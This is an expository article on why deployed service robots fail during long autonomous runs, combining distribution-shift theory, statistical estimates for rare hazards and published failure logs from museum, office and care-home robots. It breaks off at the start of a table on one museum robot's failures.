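# What long-term autonomy failures of deployed service robots reveal about out-of-distribution behavior

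## Service robots, long runs and distribution shift

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial automation, such as guiding museum visitors, carrying meals, scrubbing floors, checking stock in a shop or patrolling an office at night. The standards body ISO (2021) defines the category by its tasks, in personal or professional use. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) defines it by place: service robots work for or alongside people in surroundings that nobody has specially adapted for them. Those surroundings may help explain why the robots fail. Factory and warehouse robots run for years, according to the same survey, because their operators create fully known environments in which the automation controls most of the movement. A service robot has to deal with changes that other people make, such as a bed parked in a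 hospital corridor.

Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500 of these. The federation surveys a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale the result up to the whole industry, so the true number is probably higher. According to its release on 2024 sales, *service robots see global growth boom*, much of the transport happens indoors, away from public traffic, while guide and information robots work in shops, malls and at front desks. *Pilot results* (Carey, 2022) covers outdoor trials in which sidewalk delivery robots completed 3,000 trips in Pittsburgh, Detroit, San Jose and Miami-Dade County with no reported pedestrian safety incident. It suggests that the design and upkeep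 of the streets would probably limit larger deployments.

Long-term autonomy means operation over weeks, months or years with little or no expert help. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016), which describes robots in offices and elderly care, sets the standard for an indoor service robot at several weeks of continuous running. In *Sobi* (Stuede, Westermann and colleagues, 2021), a guide robot ran indoors for 16 days and covered 66.6 km, recharging itself between patrols.

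Surroundings can change during runs of this length. Kunze and colleagues sort the changes by speed, from people crossing the robot's view, to furniture moving between two visits to a room, to surfaces wearing over the years. In *Towards Long-term Autonomy*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022) add that some changes are regular, like day and night, and others are random, like what people wear. They conclude that no static model can fully fit a changing environment.

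### One delivery, stage by stage

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a reception desk to an office down the hall. Navigation systems differ in detail from maker to maker, but anyone can inspect Navigation2, which is free and built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used robotics toolkit. *The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020) describes Navigation2 and reports a test on two wheeled robots in a university building full of students, over 37.4 miles and 22.8 hours, without a collision.

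The delivery starts with sensor readings. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever its beam strikes, a depth camera does the same for each pixel of an image, and counters on the wheels record how far they have turned. The software treats a return at two metres as a solid object two metres away, but sunlight can make that assumption wrong. The CoBots were four robots that escorted visitors and carried objects, mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, and their sensors were not rated for direct sunlight. Biswas and Veloso (2016) report in *The 1,000-km Challenge* that bright light occasionally produced false obstacles that stopped the robots.

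The next step is localisation, which estimates where the robot is on its map. In the marathon test, Navigation2 used adaptive Monte Carlo localisation, which keeps many guesses of the robot's position and heading. After each small movement, the software shifts every guess by the motion the wheel counters measured, plus some random error. It then gives each guess x_i a weight proportional to p(z | x_i, m), the probability of the laser reading z if the robot stood at x_i on the map m. Finally, it copies guesses with high weights and drops most of the others.

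In that formula, the map m never changes. Biswas and Veloso write in *Episodic Non-Markov Localization* that standard methods assume readings correspond to a static map, whereas in real buildings many readings come from chairs, tables and people. These unmapped observations do little harm while enough laser rays still reach the walls. In the marathon test, too few rays sometimes reached the walls when people crowded around the robot in long corridors with repetitive features, and confidence in the position estimate dropped.

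The software tracks obstacles in a costmap, a grid that assigns each cell a penalty for driving there. One layer copies the walls from the stored map. Another adds what the laser and camera detect in three dimensions and lets each detection fade with time. A third adds a margin around everything to fit the robot's body. The fading time reflects a guess about how long things stay put after the sensors stop detecting them. Sensor placement also reflects a guess about where obstacles will be. Earlier museum robots represented the world as a flat slice and could hit objects outside it.

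A planner searches the grid once a second for the shortest route using A*, an algorithm that extends partial routes in order of their length so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. The planner treats the robot as a point that can move in any direction, which works for a round robot that turns on the spot but not for one that steers like a car. Planning also requires a free destination and a route to it. On rare occasions, students stood exactly where the robot was heading, and someone had to ask them to move. Macenski and colleagues attribute these delays to the test application rather than Navigation2, though the distinction would matter little to someone waiting for a parcel. The delays totaled less than a minute.

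A controller then turns the route into wheel speeds, adjusting the next stretch of path as people walk by. This relies on a commanded speed producing the expected motion, which can fail on carpet. Hawes and colleagues programmed their robots to command higher speeds when they got stuck on carpet.

When a stage fails, the robot runs recovery behaviours in an order set by a behaviour tree, a branching plan in which the failure of one action triggers the next. If the planner finds no route, the software erases old obstacles from the planner's costmap and tries again. The controller has a similar fallback. If these steps fail, the robot tries more drastic ones: clearing everything, spinning on the spot, and waiting for people to give way. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023) reports that such recoveries resolve the vast majority of navigation errors. They work when the problem is a stale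 reading or a passing crowd, but not when the obstacle is real and permanent. They can also do damage. *Category Theory for Autonomous Robots* (2023) notes that clearing the global map for the planner can also clear the local map that a properly working controller is using.

The two marathon robots went through 168 recoveries and still completed every task, so Macenski and colleagues reasonably argue that a recovery is not generally a sign of poor performance. A count of recoveries alone therefore does not distinguish a short wait for students from a near loss of position.

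When a robot cannot recover on its own, its last resort is to ask a person for help. On Hawes and colleagues' robots, a pressed bumper triggered a hardware cut-off that prevented driving, and the robot then displayed and spoke a request for a push. The CoBots had no arms and relied on passers-by to help at elevators; one emailed the research group after waiting more than five minutes for help. Asking for help works only if someone responds and the robot's own monitoring detects the problem, so failures that the monitoring misses go unreported.

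### What counts as a shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was designed, tuned or trained for and the conditions it is used in. An input or situation that is unlikely under the original conditions is out-of-distribution (OOD). Both terms come from machine learning, where engineers fit a model to examples (x, y) from a distribution P_train, such as a camera image x with the correct label y, "person". The data the model receives in use come from a distribution P_test, and a shift has occurred if P_test differs from P_train.

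Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, distinguish several ways deployment data can differ from training data. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and right answer, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a drone's vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. In a label shift, the mix of answers, p(y), changes while each class looks the same, as when a pedestrian detector is deployed in a country with more pedestrians. In a concept shift, the relation between input and right answer changes. For example, a drone's actuators wear out, and the same command no longer produces the motion its learned model predicts.

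Objects of a new kind deserve separate treatment because a model with a fixed list of labels may have no correct label for them. Sinha and colleagues mention a different case, a bird detector trained on land birds and tested on waterbirds, where "bird" is still a correct answer.

The distinctions matter for detection because, according to Sinha and colleagues, methods for measuring a model's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs generally work only for covariate shift. A monitor that examines only x can miss a change in the relation between input and correct action, because the input can still look familiar.

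Most of the delivery pipeline described above was not learned from data, but it can fail in the same ways as a learned model. A fixed map records one building at one time, and a threshold or sensor model reflects what an engineer expected. Sunlight on a depth camera changes the inputs. Moving a row of cabinets changes the relation between laser readings and positions, because the same reading now comes from a different position. The CoBots' route planner assumed that only humans block corridors, so any other blockage was a new kind of event.

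Sinha and colleagues write about learned components. Their terms are somewhat less precise when applied to hand-built ones, because the corridors a programmer had in mind were never a distribution that anyone sampled. Without this broader use, however, one could not compare robots of different generations. Hand-built assumptions are also sometimes reasonable. Hawes and colleagues deliberately used a fixed map because walls dominated their buildings, and they reset the robot's position each time it docked to charge. The CoBots' maps came from blueprints and left out tables and chairs, so moving a chair could not make them wrong.

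Sinha and colleagues concede that OOD has no agreed definition, and engineers often apply the label to whatever a model got wrong. Under that usage, the claim that OOD inputs cause failures is true by definition and explains nothing. The label has to be based on the conditions the robot faced, which an observer can in principle describe before knowing how the robot performed.

A model may fail even if P_test equals P_train exactly, because its finite training data hardly covered some rare inputs. Yan and colleagues note that only one of the 328,000 pictures in COCO, a standard image collection, shows fog. A foggy morning is a rare input for a robot in a dry city, but deploying the robot in a foggy port shifts the whole input distribution. Many OOD inputs, however, do no harm. A drone that overlooks an unfamiliar bird far away flies on, while one that overlooks a nearby tree may crash, which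 is why Sinha and colleagues want engineers to judge the whole robot and not the model alone.

### Measures of long-term autonomy

Four measures recur in studies of long deployments. Two of them count interventions, which are times when a person must act for the robot to continue.

| Measure | How to compute it | What can raise it without a better robot |
|---|---|---|
| Total system lifetime | Time the robot stays available before an unrecoverable failure or an unrequested expert intervention | Standing idle |
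| Autonomy percentage | Time spent on tasks, divided by the time allowed for autonomous operation | Long tasks with little movement |
| Mean distance between interventions | Distance covered autonomously, divided by the number of interventions | Easy routes, or a narrow definition of intervention |
| Mean time between interventions | Time covered autonomously, divided by the number of interventions | Idle hours, or a narrow definition of intervention |

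Hawes and colleagues paired the first two because a system that does nothing can trivially reach a long lifetime. A parked robot does not get stuck or lost. The autonomy percentage only partly corrects for this, because a robot that shows information on a screen in a lobby can spend tens of minutes on one task while hardly moving. Hawes and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure measures how good the service is.

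A robot standing still adds to its running time but not to its distance, so distance between interventions is harder to inflate, though it depends on what counts as an intervention. Biswas and Veloso, who were studying localisation, counted the times an operator had to reset the robot's position, so their figure excludes help at elevators.

*AutoInspect* (2024), which describes a walking robot that inspected an industrial site, shows how much these choices can change a result. The robot's operators logged 25 interventions: twelve minor, nine serious, such as restarting the navigation software, and four fatal, which meant restarting the entire software stack or rebooting the robot's payload. Excluding the minor ones, the mean time between interventions was 78 hours, which implies a total of about 1,014 hours, or six weeks. Counting all 25 lowers the mean to about 41 hours. The robot spent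 only 13 hours of that total on missions, in which it walked 13.6 km, so there was one serious or fatal intervention for every hour of mission time. The mean also doesn't show that the interventions tended to come in clusters, probably because a single configuration or hardware problem caused repeated failures.

### Fault, edge case or general limit

Numbers like these show how often a robot needed help, but not whether a given failure was an ordinary fault, an edge case or a sign of a general limit.

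An ordinary fault is a hardware breakdown, software bug or network problem that can occur in normal surroundings. Hawes and colleagues' longest run ended when the robot's motors stopped responding to commands, a problem that a firmware update later fixed. Some ordinary faults emerge only during long runs. In the *AutoInspect* deployment, several interventions resulted from a localisation bug that appeared only after heat had slowed the computer down.

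One CoBot encountered an edge case, a rare situation its designers had not provided for, when an occupant of the building barricaded a corridor with cardboard boxes. The robot stopped and emailed its developers, who later made the robots pass the occupant's office more slowly to reduce the noise.

A general limit is a weakness that causes failures across sites and manufacturers whenever conditions differ from those the robots were designed for. Losing track of position among people and furniture may be one. Although they used different robots and localisation software, Macenski and colleagues saw position estimates degrade this way in Spain, and Biswas and Veloso saw it in Pittsburgh, where the CoBots used to get lost on floors with too few visible walls.

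The boxes show how hard it can be to tell whether a failure was rare in exposure, unknown in kind, or both. Office workers surely seldom build a barricade against a noisy robot, but boxes in a corridor are common, and a planner that assumes only humans block the way would have the same trouble in any building that takes deliveries. Separating the two requires knowing the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for the failure. Here that means counting how many corridors the robots drove down, and in how many of them something other than a person stood in the way.

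## What theory predicts about rare cases and changed conditions

Statisticians have developed ways to reason about hazards that nobody has listed, even though exposures to them can't be counted. Learning theorists have derived upper limits on a model's error when its surroundings change. Most of this work comes from other fields, including spam filtering, surgery and the counting of animal species, and some of its assumptions fit robots poorly.

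### A ceiling on error in new conditions

Suppose a cleaning robot has a camera model that labels each patch of floor "free" or "blocked". Engineers trained the model in an office building, and the robot now moves to a hospital. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how often such a two-way classifier can be wrong in the new place. Let H be the set of models that the engineers' method could have produced. Then for every model h in H,

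error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ.

The old error is the share of floor patches that the model mislabels in the office, say 2%. Engineers can measure this error before the robot leaves the building.

The divergence d measures how far the two places differ in ways that models in H can detect. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of office images and some fraction of hospital images. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of models, is ½ d. If two models disagree on 1% of office patches but on 31% of hospital patches, perhaps because they classify shiny linoleum differently, ½ d is at least 0.30. Disagreement matters because one of the two models must be wrong. Engineers can approximate d without labels by training a separate classifier to tell office images from hospital images. Higher accuracy indicates a larger divergence. With finite samples,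 the full bound gains another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The joint error λ is the lowest total of office error and hospital error that any single model in H can achieve. Suppose a dark, glossy patch in the office is always polished floor, while in the hospital it is often a spill that the robot must avoid. The correct answer for the same pixels then differs between the two places, so every model is wrong somewhere and λ is large. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that when λ is large, nobody can expect to find a good model for the new place by training only in the old one. Input monitors can miss this kind of change, called concept shift, because they estimate d and give no information about λ.

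With λ at 0.03, the ceiling in this example is 35%, but the model's real error in the hospital could still be 2% or lower. The divergence d comes from the worst pair of models in H, and the robot's model may behave very differently from both. If its predictions don't depend on wall colour, for example, repainting the walls can raise d without adding any errors. The ceiling can even exceed 100%, which makes it uninformative. A high ceiling is therefore a reason to test the robot in the hospital first, but it doesn't predict the result. Engineers would learn more from a low ceiling, but calculating λ requires labelled images from the hospital, which they don't have.

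The bound also concerns the average error of one classifier, so a mislabelled patch at the top of a staircase counts the same as one beside a skirting board.

Ben-David and colleagues also studied training on a few labelled examples from the new place together with the old examples. If the new examples get weight α and the old ones get 1 − α, the weighted error differs from the true error in the new place by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ). As α rises, the difference between the buildings matters less, but the model depends more on a small sample. In tests on classifying the sentiment of texts, intermediate weights did better than using only old data, using only new data or counting every example equally.

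### Small chances over long runs

A robot can fail often over a long run even if its surroundings don't change. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of failing at each doorway, and that failures are independent. It will get through a demonstration with 50 doorways about 95% of the time. At 100 doorways a day, it would reach 2,000 doorways in 20 days, but its chance of passing them all without failing is only 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. A breakdown in the third week is therefore poor evidence of a distribution shift, because a small, constant failure rate predicts it too.

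Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose half of all buildings have glass doors that give the robot a 0.2% chance of failing at each doorway, and the robot never fails in the other half. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but about 51% of robots would now pass 2,000 doorways without failing: all of those in buildings without glass doors and about 2% of the rest. Success in one building would then be weak evidence of how a robot will perform in the next.

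Sinha and colleagues point to the same problem within a single trip. Engineers train a vehicle's camera model on shuffled images from many kinds of weather, but the vehicle will probably meet only one kind on any one trip, so errors caused by the weather occur together. Suppose a model misses an obstacle in 10% of images, and the robot hits the obstacle if the model misses it five times in a row. If the misses are independent, this happens once in 100,000 approaches. If they all come from low sun that lasts for the whole approach, it happens in close to 10% of approaches.

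### When one mistake leads to the next

A robot's own actions can also lead it into unfamiliar conditions. In imitation learning, engineers record an expert doing a task and train a policy to copy the expert. The policy is a model that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the usual way of judging such a policy can be far too optimistic, because the policy's actions affect its later inputs.

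A delivery robot might learn to steer from recordings of a person who always drove it down the middle of the corridor. If a slight steering error brings the robot close to a wall, its next command is less reliable because the recordings contain few views of a wall from so near. That command may bring the robot closer still.

A policy that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visited would make Tε mistakes on average over a task of T steps if mistakes had no after-effects. But a mistake can take the policy off the expert's path, and it may then err at every remaining step. The chance of leaving the path is roughly Tε and at most T steps remain, which gives a bound of T²ε expected mistakes. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no after-effects. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and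 Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that mistakes do grow quadratically with T on some tasks, so the quadratic growth is not just a product of loose mathematics.

Ross and colleagues also showed that the extra cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T, if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. Let ε be the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and let u be the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the expert then took over immediately. The extra cost of the whole run is at most uTε, and u stays small under that condition. To reduce ε, they proposed DAgger, which runs the policy, collects the expert's choice of action in the situations the policy reaches, adds those choices to the training data, and retrains the policy. DAgger did better than earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario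 Bros.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when a robot learns by imitation to choose continuous actions, such as a steering angle or joint speed, its error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. In their construction, the demonstrations fit two different systems, and the behaviour that works in one destabilises the other. The result applies to smooth policies without memory that choose actions in a simple, nearly deterministic way. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, as can training on sufficiently varied demonstrations.

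Experiments suggest that compounding error is one problem among several. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, asked why robot arms do better when they carry out several actions in a row before taking a new observation. The standard explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, the best number of actions per sequence changed much less when they reduced compounding errors directly than when they switched to a demonstrator that did not rely on memory. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that the practice reduces compounding error, but traced part of its benefit to an effect like averaging over several models.

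Most of the navigation software described earlier is not trained by imitation, but its errors can compound in a similar way. A wrong position estimate can send the robot down the wrong corridor, where the laser readings match the map even less. Hawes and colleagues' robots limited this by correcting their position whenever they docked to charge, so T is the time since the last docking, not the months since installation. Compounding therefore explains a robot getting lost in an afternoon better than it explains a decline over a year.

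### Hazards that nobody has met yet

We can also reverse the doorway calculation to estimate how high a robot's failure rate θ could be after it has passed n doorways without failing. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) describes the usual method, which is to solve (1 − θ)^n = 0.05 for the rate at which a run without failures would have only a 5% chance. For small θ, this gives θ ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who report that an operation has had no complications.

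The 3,000 sidewalk deliveries in Carey's account, with no reported pedestrian safety incident, are thus compatible with a rate of up to one incident per 1,000 trips. At that rate, a fleet making 100,000 trips a year would have about 100 incidents. No one can assess a company's claim that a failure is rare without knowing how many trips the claim is based on.

The ceiling also depends on how thoroughly failures are detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check any report of "zero events" for how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a robot's monitoring catches only half of its failures, the ceiling doubles to 6/n. If it catches none, as with silent failures, a clean log gives no evidence about how often the robot fails.

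The rule gives an upper limit, which can mislead when treated as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that in drug safety the rule can make unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are. The same can happen with a robot's hazard list. Over 300 trips, a hazard that never occurred has an upper limit of 1%, while one that stopped the robot once has an observed rate of 0.33%. Ranking hazards by these two numbers would put the one that never occurred above the one that did.

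The rule also covers only one hazard, which must be named in advance. To cover 100 unseen hazards at once, the standard correction raises the ceiling from 3/n to about 7.6/n. Painsky derived a ceiling that does not grow with the number of hazards, but it still applies to each unseen hazard separately. If each of 100 hazards had a 0.05% chance of stopping the robot on a given trip, together they would stop it on about one trip in 20.

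Unseen hazards can be assessed as a group with a different method, which Alan Turing suggested and Good (1953) developed in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*. After catching N animals, of which n₁ belong to species caught exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about n₁/N. One way to see why is to set aside each animal in turn. Its species is missing from the rest of the sample in exactly n₁ of the N cases. If a robot's log holds 400 failures, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 3%.

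Invented logs from two robots illustrate what this adds to a plain failure rate. Each robot makes 10,000 trips and fails whenever it meets a hazard.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
| Hazards behind them | 100, met once each | 1, met 100 times |
| Estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind | 100/100 = 100% | 0/100 = 0% |
| Failures that a fix for one hazard would have prevented | 1 | 100 |

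The two robots have the same failure rate and, on equal routes, the same mean distance between interventions. Robot B needs one repair. The 0% estimate for other kinds of failure is not a guarantee, because by the rule of three they could still make up as much as 3% of its failures. Robot A fails routinely even though each of its hazards is rare. Its engineers could write a hundred patches and see hardly any improvement, because nearly every failure will be one they have not patched.

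The estimate assumes random draws from an unchanging population, but a robot's surroundings change with the seasons and its engineers keep fixing problems. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that even with random draws, no method estimates the unseen share well for every possible population.

For robots, I'd put more weight on a further difficulty, which is that somebody has to decide what counts as a kind.

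A long list of edge cases can result from one general limitation. Robot A's hundred hazards might be a ladder, a mop bucket, a fallen coat and 97 other objects, all of which stopped it because its planner was designed on the assumption that only people block corridors. Sorting the failures by cause instead of by object would reduce the number of kinds from 100 to one, and the estimate from 100% to 0%.

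### Judging the whole robot

All these results concern a classifier, a policy or a list of events. Sinha and colleagues judge the robot as a whole, dividing the problem by timescale.

The robot has a fraction of a second to detect that a component has become unreliable and respond sensibly. It always has to choose some action, and even a fallback can be dangerous. For example, a drone whose camera has become unreliable should perhaps land, but it should not land on a busy road.

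Over a whole task, errors cluster, as in the low-sun example. The robot also has some control over how unfamiliar its conditions become. If engineers collected their data by flying a drone slowly, the drone can keep to slow flight and avoid the shift that aggressive flight would create.

Over months, engineers collect data from the fleet and retrain. Sinha and colleagues doubt that adding the new data alone will fix very rare failures. They also warn against saving data only when the robot fails, because components err often while complete failures are, or should be, extremely rare. Training for the best average performance can hide a weakness too. A home robot that gets better at loading dishwashers but worse at sweeping may look improved in the laboratory and still disappoint a household that mostly wants the floor swept.

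Later work has mainly extended the real-time part. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor that distinguishes erratic behaviour, which needs a fast response, from a lack of progress on the task, which is less urgent. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts the outcome of the robot's planned action, since a scene can look normal just before a bad move. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports that in a reel-packing task, the monitor caught 15 of 18 failures and the robot recovered from 13.

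The system-level view makes deployment logs harder to interpret, because the better a robot copes as a whole, the fewer traces its weak components leave. It is also unclear whether passers-by who press elevator buttons for the robot count as part of the system. Still, Sinha and colleagues give a good reason to study such logs. Experimenters often create OOD conditions with crude changes, such as swapping cups for bowls, and the field lacks tests that resemble the failures of a mature robot in daily use.

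### Four tests for the evidence

The theory suggests four questions to ask about any recorded failure. They are this reference's own criteria and not an established standard.

1. Does the failure recur across makers and sites?
2. Does its rate rise with measured change in the surroundings?
3. Is it silent?
4. Does a fix carry over to similar cases?

A failure that recurs across companies and buildings suggests a general limit rather than one company's bug or one building's oddity. But robots from different makers often share parts, and two that run the same navigation software or carry the same laser scanner can share an ordinary fault. A lack of observed failures can also mislead. By the rule of three, a robot that has passed 30 glass walls without trouble could still fail at one in ten.

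A failure rate that rises with change points to a distribution shift, while a constant rate fits an ordinary fault, as in the doorway example. As with the OOD label, someone has to measure the change independently of the failures. Logs of one type of robot in several kinds of place, such as the CoBots', come closest to allowing this. Even then, other things may change at the same time. A crowded lobby brings both more unmapped observations and more encounters per hour, and the robot's wheels wear over the same period in which furniture is moved. A constant rate does not rule out a distribution shift either. Under the Ben-David bound, error can stay level despite a large shift, and the observers may have measured a change that was irrelevant to the task, like the repainted walls.

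A silent failure, which the robot does not report, suggests that the monitoring relies on the same mistaken assumption as the component it monitors. The CoBot's planner was wrong about the barricade of boxes, but the robot reported the problem, so that failure was not silent. Silent failures are better evidence about the monitor than about the surroundings, however, since a frozen sensor that keeps sending its last reading can cause one in an ordinary corridor. Counting them also requires an outside observer, because the robot's own log will probably omit them.

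An ordinary fault usually disappears everywhere once engineers repair it, but if a patch fixes one case and the robot keeps failing in similar ones, the weakness is probably broader than that case. Slowing the CoBots down outside one office satisfied its occupant but would not have helped with a stack of parcels in the next corridor. This test depends on which cases count as similar, so engineers could choose ones that make the fix look better than it is. Failures can also stop because the robot no longer encounters the hazard. If staff put tape on every glass wall or close a corridor to the robot, the log will immediately show fewer failures, but the robot will be as likely as before to hit an untaped glass wall if it encounters one.

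## Failure logs from offices, museums and care homes

Researchers have published detailed failure logs for only a few service robots that worked for weeks or months. STRANDS, a European research project, ran robots built by MetraLabs in a care home in Vienna and in English offices. Lindsey, a similar MetraLabs robot, guides visitors around an archaeology museum in Lincoln, England. TritonBot greeted people and gave tours in an office building at the University of California San Diego. The remaining logs cover Sobi, a guide robot that patrolled a university building in Hannover, and the walking inspection robot described in *AutoInspect*.

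Some problems in these logs ended a run or needed an expert, but far more delayed the robot for a minute or two. The two kinds have different causes, so a combined total would mean little.

### What ended the runs

Hawes and colleagues report on four STRANDS deployments in 2014 and 2015. The robots ran for 104 days in total, covered 116 km and completed 8,444 tasks, such as checking fire doors or showing care-home residents the day's menu.

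| | Care 2014 | Security 2014 | Care 2015 | Security 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 27.9 km | 20.6 km | 23.4 km | 44.3 km |
| Tasks completed | 1,985 | 963 | 865 | 4,631 |
| Separate runs | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Longest run | 7 days 3 hours | 6 days 19 hours | 15 days 6 hours | 28 days |
| Autonomy percentage | 39% | 18% | 54% | 51% |

The longest run grew from seven days in 2014, against a target of 15, to 28 days in 2015, against a target of 30. The average run grew from about 28 hours to almost nine days. Hawes and colleagues attribute most of the 2014 failures to fragile software, whose components crashed or waited for one another forever. In Quartz's *Meet Henry, he'll be taking care of you when you're old*, project leader Nick Hawes said that in an early trial the robot had needed more expert input than the team wanted. For 2015 the team wrote components that checked whether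 the services they relied on were running, kept errors from spreading, and restarted crashed programs automatically. If better software lengthened the runs this much, the robots' surroundings probably played little part in ending most of the early ones.

Four of the seven runs in 2015 ended because of hardware or software faults outside the team's own code, a category in which Hawes and colleagues mention USB drivers, power cables and network problems. Two ended because of the team's own bugs, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. None ended because the robot met surroundings it couldn't handle. But with only seven runs, the calculation behind the rule of three shows that the log is compatible with up to about a third of runs ending that way.

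Sobi's log looks similar. During its 16 days, Stuede and colleagues had to step in four times when the robot had not requested help. Twice a software error blocked the signal to return to the charger, once several programs kept restarting in a deadlock, and once a docking attempt failed and the robot shut itself down. The other 27 docking attempts succeeded.

The AutoInspect deployments show that a symptom can easily suggest the wrong cause. In 49 days at a robotics test facility, several of the 25 interventions came from a bug that appeared only after heat had slowed the processor. A cooler computer would have avoided them in the same building. But operators also corrected the robot's position by hand three times and restarted the localisation software once, which could suggest that the robot was getting lost because the building had changed.

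A second AutoInspect deployment, 35 days at the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor in Oxfordshire, helped to explain the first. Operators logged 16 interventions there, of which one was serious and five were fatal. All five fatal interventions occurred because a program that managed the others sometimes shut everything down when an operator reconnected to the robot. Construction and maintenance kept changing the schedule at the reactor, so operators reconnected more often and the team noticed the bug. The team now suspects that it also caused three of the four fatal interventions at the test facility, which they couldn't explain at the time. Exposure to the bug depended on the number of reconnections, which days or kilometres of operation would not have measured.

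*Reliability Engineering for Long-term Deployment of Autonomous Service Robots* (Wang, 2020) gives the longest list of ordinary faults, covering TritonBot and its sister robot BoxBot. In the first month, in 2018, BoxBot drained its batteries so far that they then lasted ten minutes instead of 12 hours. A caster on TritonBot came loose. TritonBot also lost its Wi-Fi connection about once every three days, until the developers wrote a script that checked the network every minute and reset it when necessary.

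When TritonBot's charging port broke, the docking program ended after five attempts. The program one level up still detected a low battery, so it restarted the docking program. The robot drove back and forth until a student stopped it. Both programs worked as intended, and the failure did not require unusual surroundings.

*Robotic Reliability Engineering* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a related weakness in TritonBot, which depended on one computer for nearly everything, including the tools for rescuing it. If the computer's Bluetooth software failed, the developers could no longer drive the robot by hand, and if its network failed, they could not connect to it.

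In 2018 a logging program stopped responding three times, each time stalling the program that controlled the robot's behaviour. Similar stalls returned in autumn 2019 after an update to a shared software library. They account for 14 of the 46 entries in the operator's log for that deployment. Wang left the problem in place to study a recurring failure, so the count partly reflects that decision.

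Wang gives a mean time between failures of 57 hours for that autumn, but that figure probably includes time when the robot was off or charging. The robot worked for only 195 hours, which would mean three or four failures at that rate, yet the logging problem alone stalled it about once every 14 working hours.

Over the summer of 2019, between the two touring deployments, both robots stood still in rooms with restricted access and offered trivia questions. BoxBot ran for 2,431 hours without a failure, and TritonBot's failures were about 950 hours apart. These results are weak evidence that driving around in public causes most breakdowns, because the logging problem accounts for much of the autumn figure. The robots also met hardly anyone while they stood still, and TritonBot spent only 1.1 hours of the whole summer interacting with people.

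### What only interrupted them

Even the 28-day run included many stops. Hawes and colleagues counted the robots' attempts to recover from navigation failures in the two 2015 deployments:

| Problem | Response | Successful attempts | Unsuccessful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked navigation | Wait and retry, back up, then ask for help | 707 | 993 |
| Bumper pressed | Ask for a push | 177 | 148 |
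| Stuck on carpet | Command higher wheel speeds | 16 | 247 |

Only 39% of these attempts succeeded, yet runs lasted weeks. The counting rule explains most of this apparent discrepancy. An attempt counted as successful if no further failure followed within one minute or one metre of travel, so a robot that got free on its ninth try added eight failures and one success to the count.

Under this rule, the last attempt in a series counts as a success unless the run ends there. The 900 successes are therefore a better estimate of the number of separate incidents than the 2,288 attempts. The robots drove 67.7 km in 2015, so they had roughly one incident every 75 metres.

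The carpet row averages 16 attempts per success. Raising the wheel speed was clearly a poor remedy, even if some of those series ended with a success in another row, for example when the robot asked for help and someone pushed it free.

Stuede and colleagues used almost the same rule for Sobi. When the robot detected that it had lost its position, it first turned slowly on the spot, which worked in 64 of 76 cases. In the other 12, it restarted its localisation software and turned again, which worked eight times. In the last four, it asked a remote supervisor to mark its position on the map. When navigation was blocked, waiting and retrying worked in 71% of 194 attempts, and backing up worked in 49% of 41. A supervisor had to drive the robot remotely five times.

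Sobi requested remote help nine times, more often when the building had changed a lot. Many doors that were closed when the team made the map stood open, or closed fire doors and obstacles blocked the route. This is the most direct link to a distribution shift in any of these logs, though Stuede and colleagues don't report how many of the nine requests came on days when the building had changed a lot.

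In its first month, TritonBot failed to reach its destination on 44 of 1,722 trips. Wang attributes 40 of those failures to timeouts and obstacles, mostly people. Two stretches of one wide aisle accounted for 20 failures. Wang saw people there block the robot on purpose, apparently to test it, but lacked the data to say how often this caused the failures.

Lindsey's log is the largest. *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment* (Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide) reports 11,325 failures between January 2019 and October 2022.

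| Failure | Count | Visitors helped | Robot recovered after help |
|---|---|---|---|
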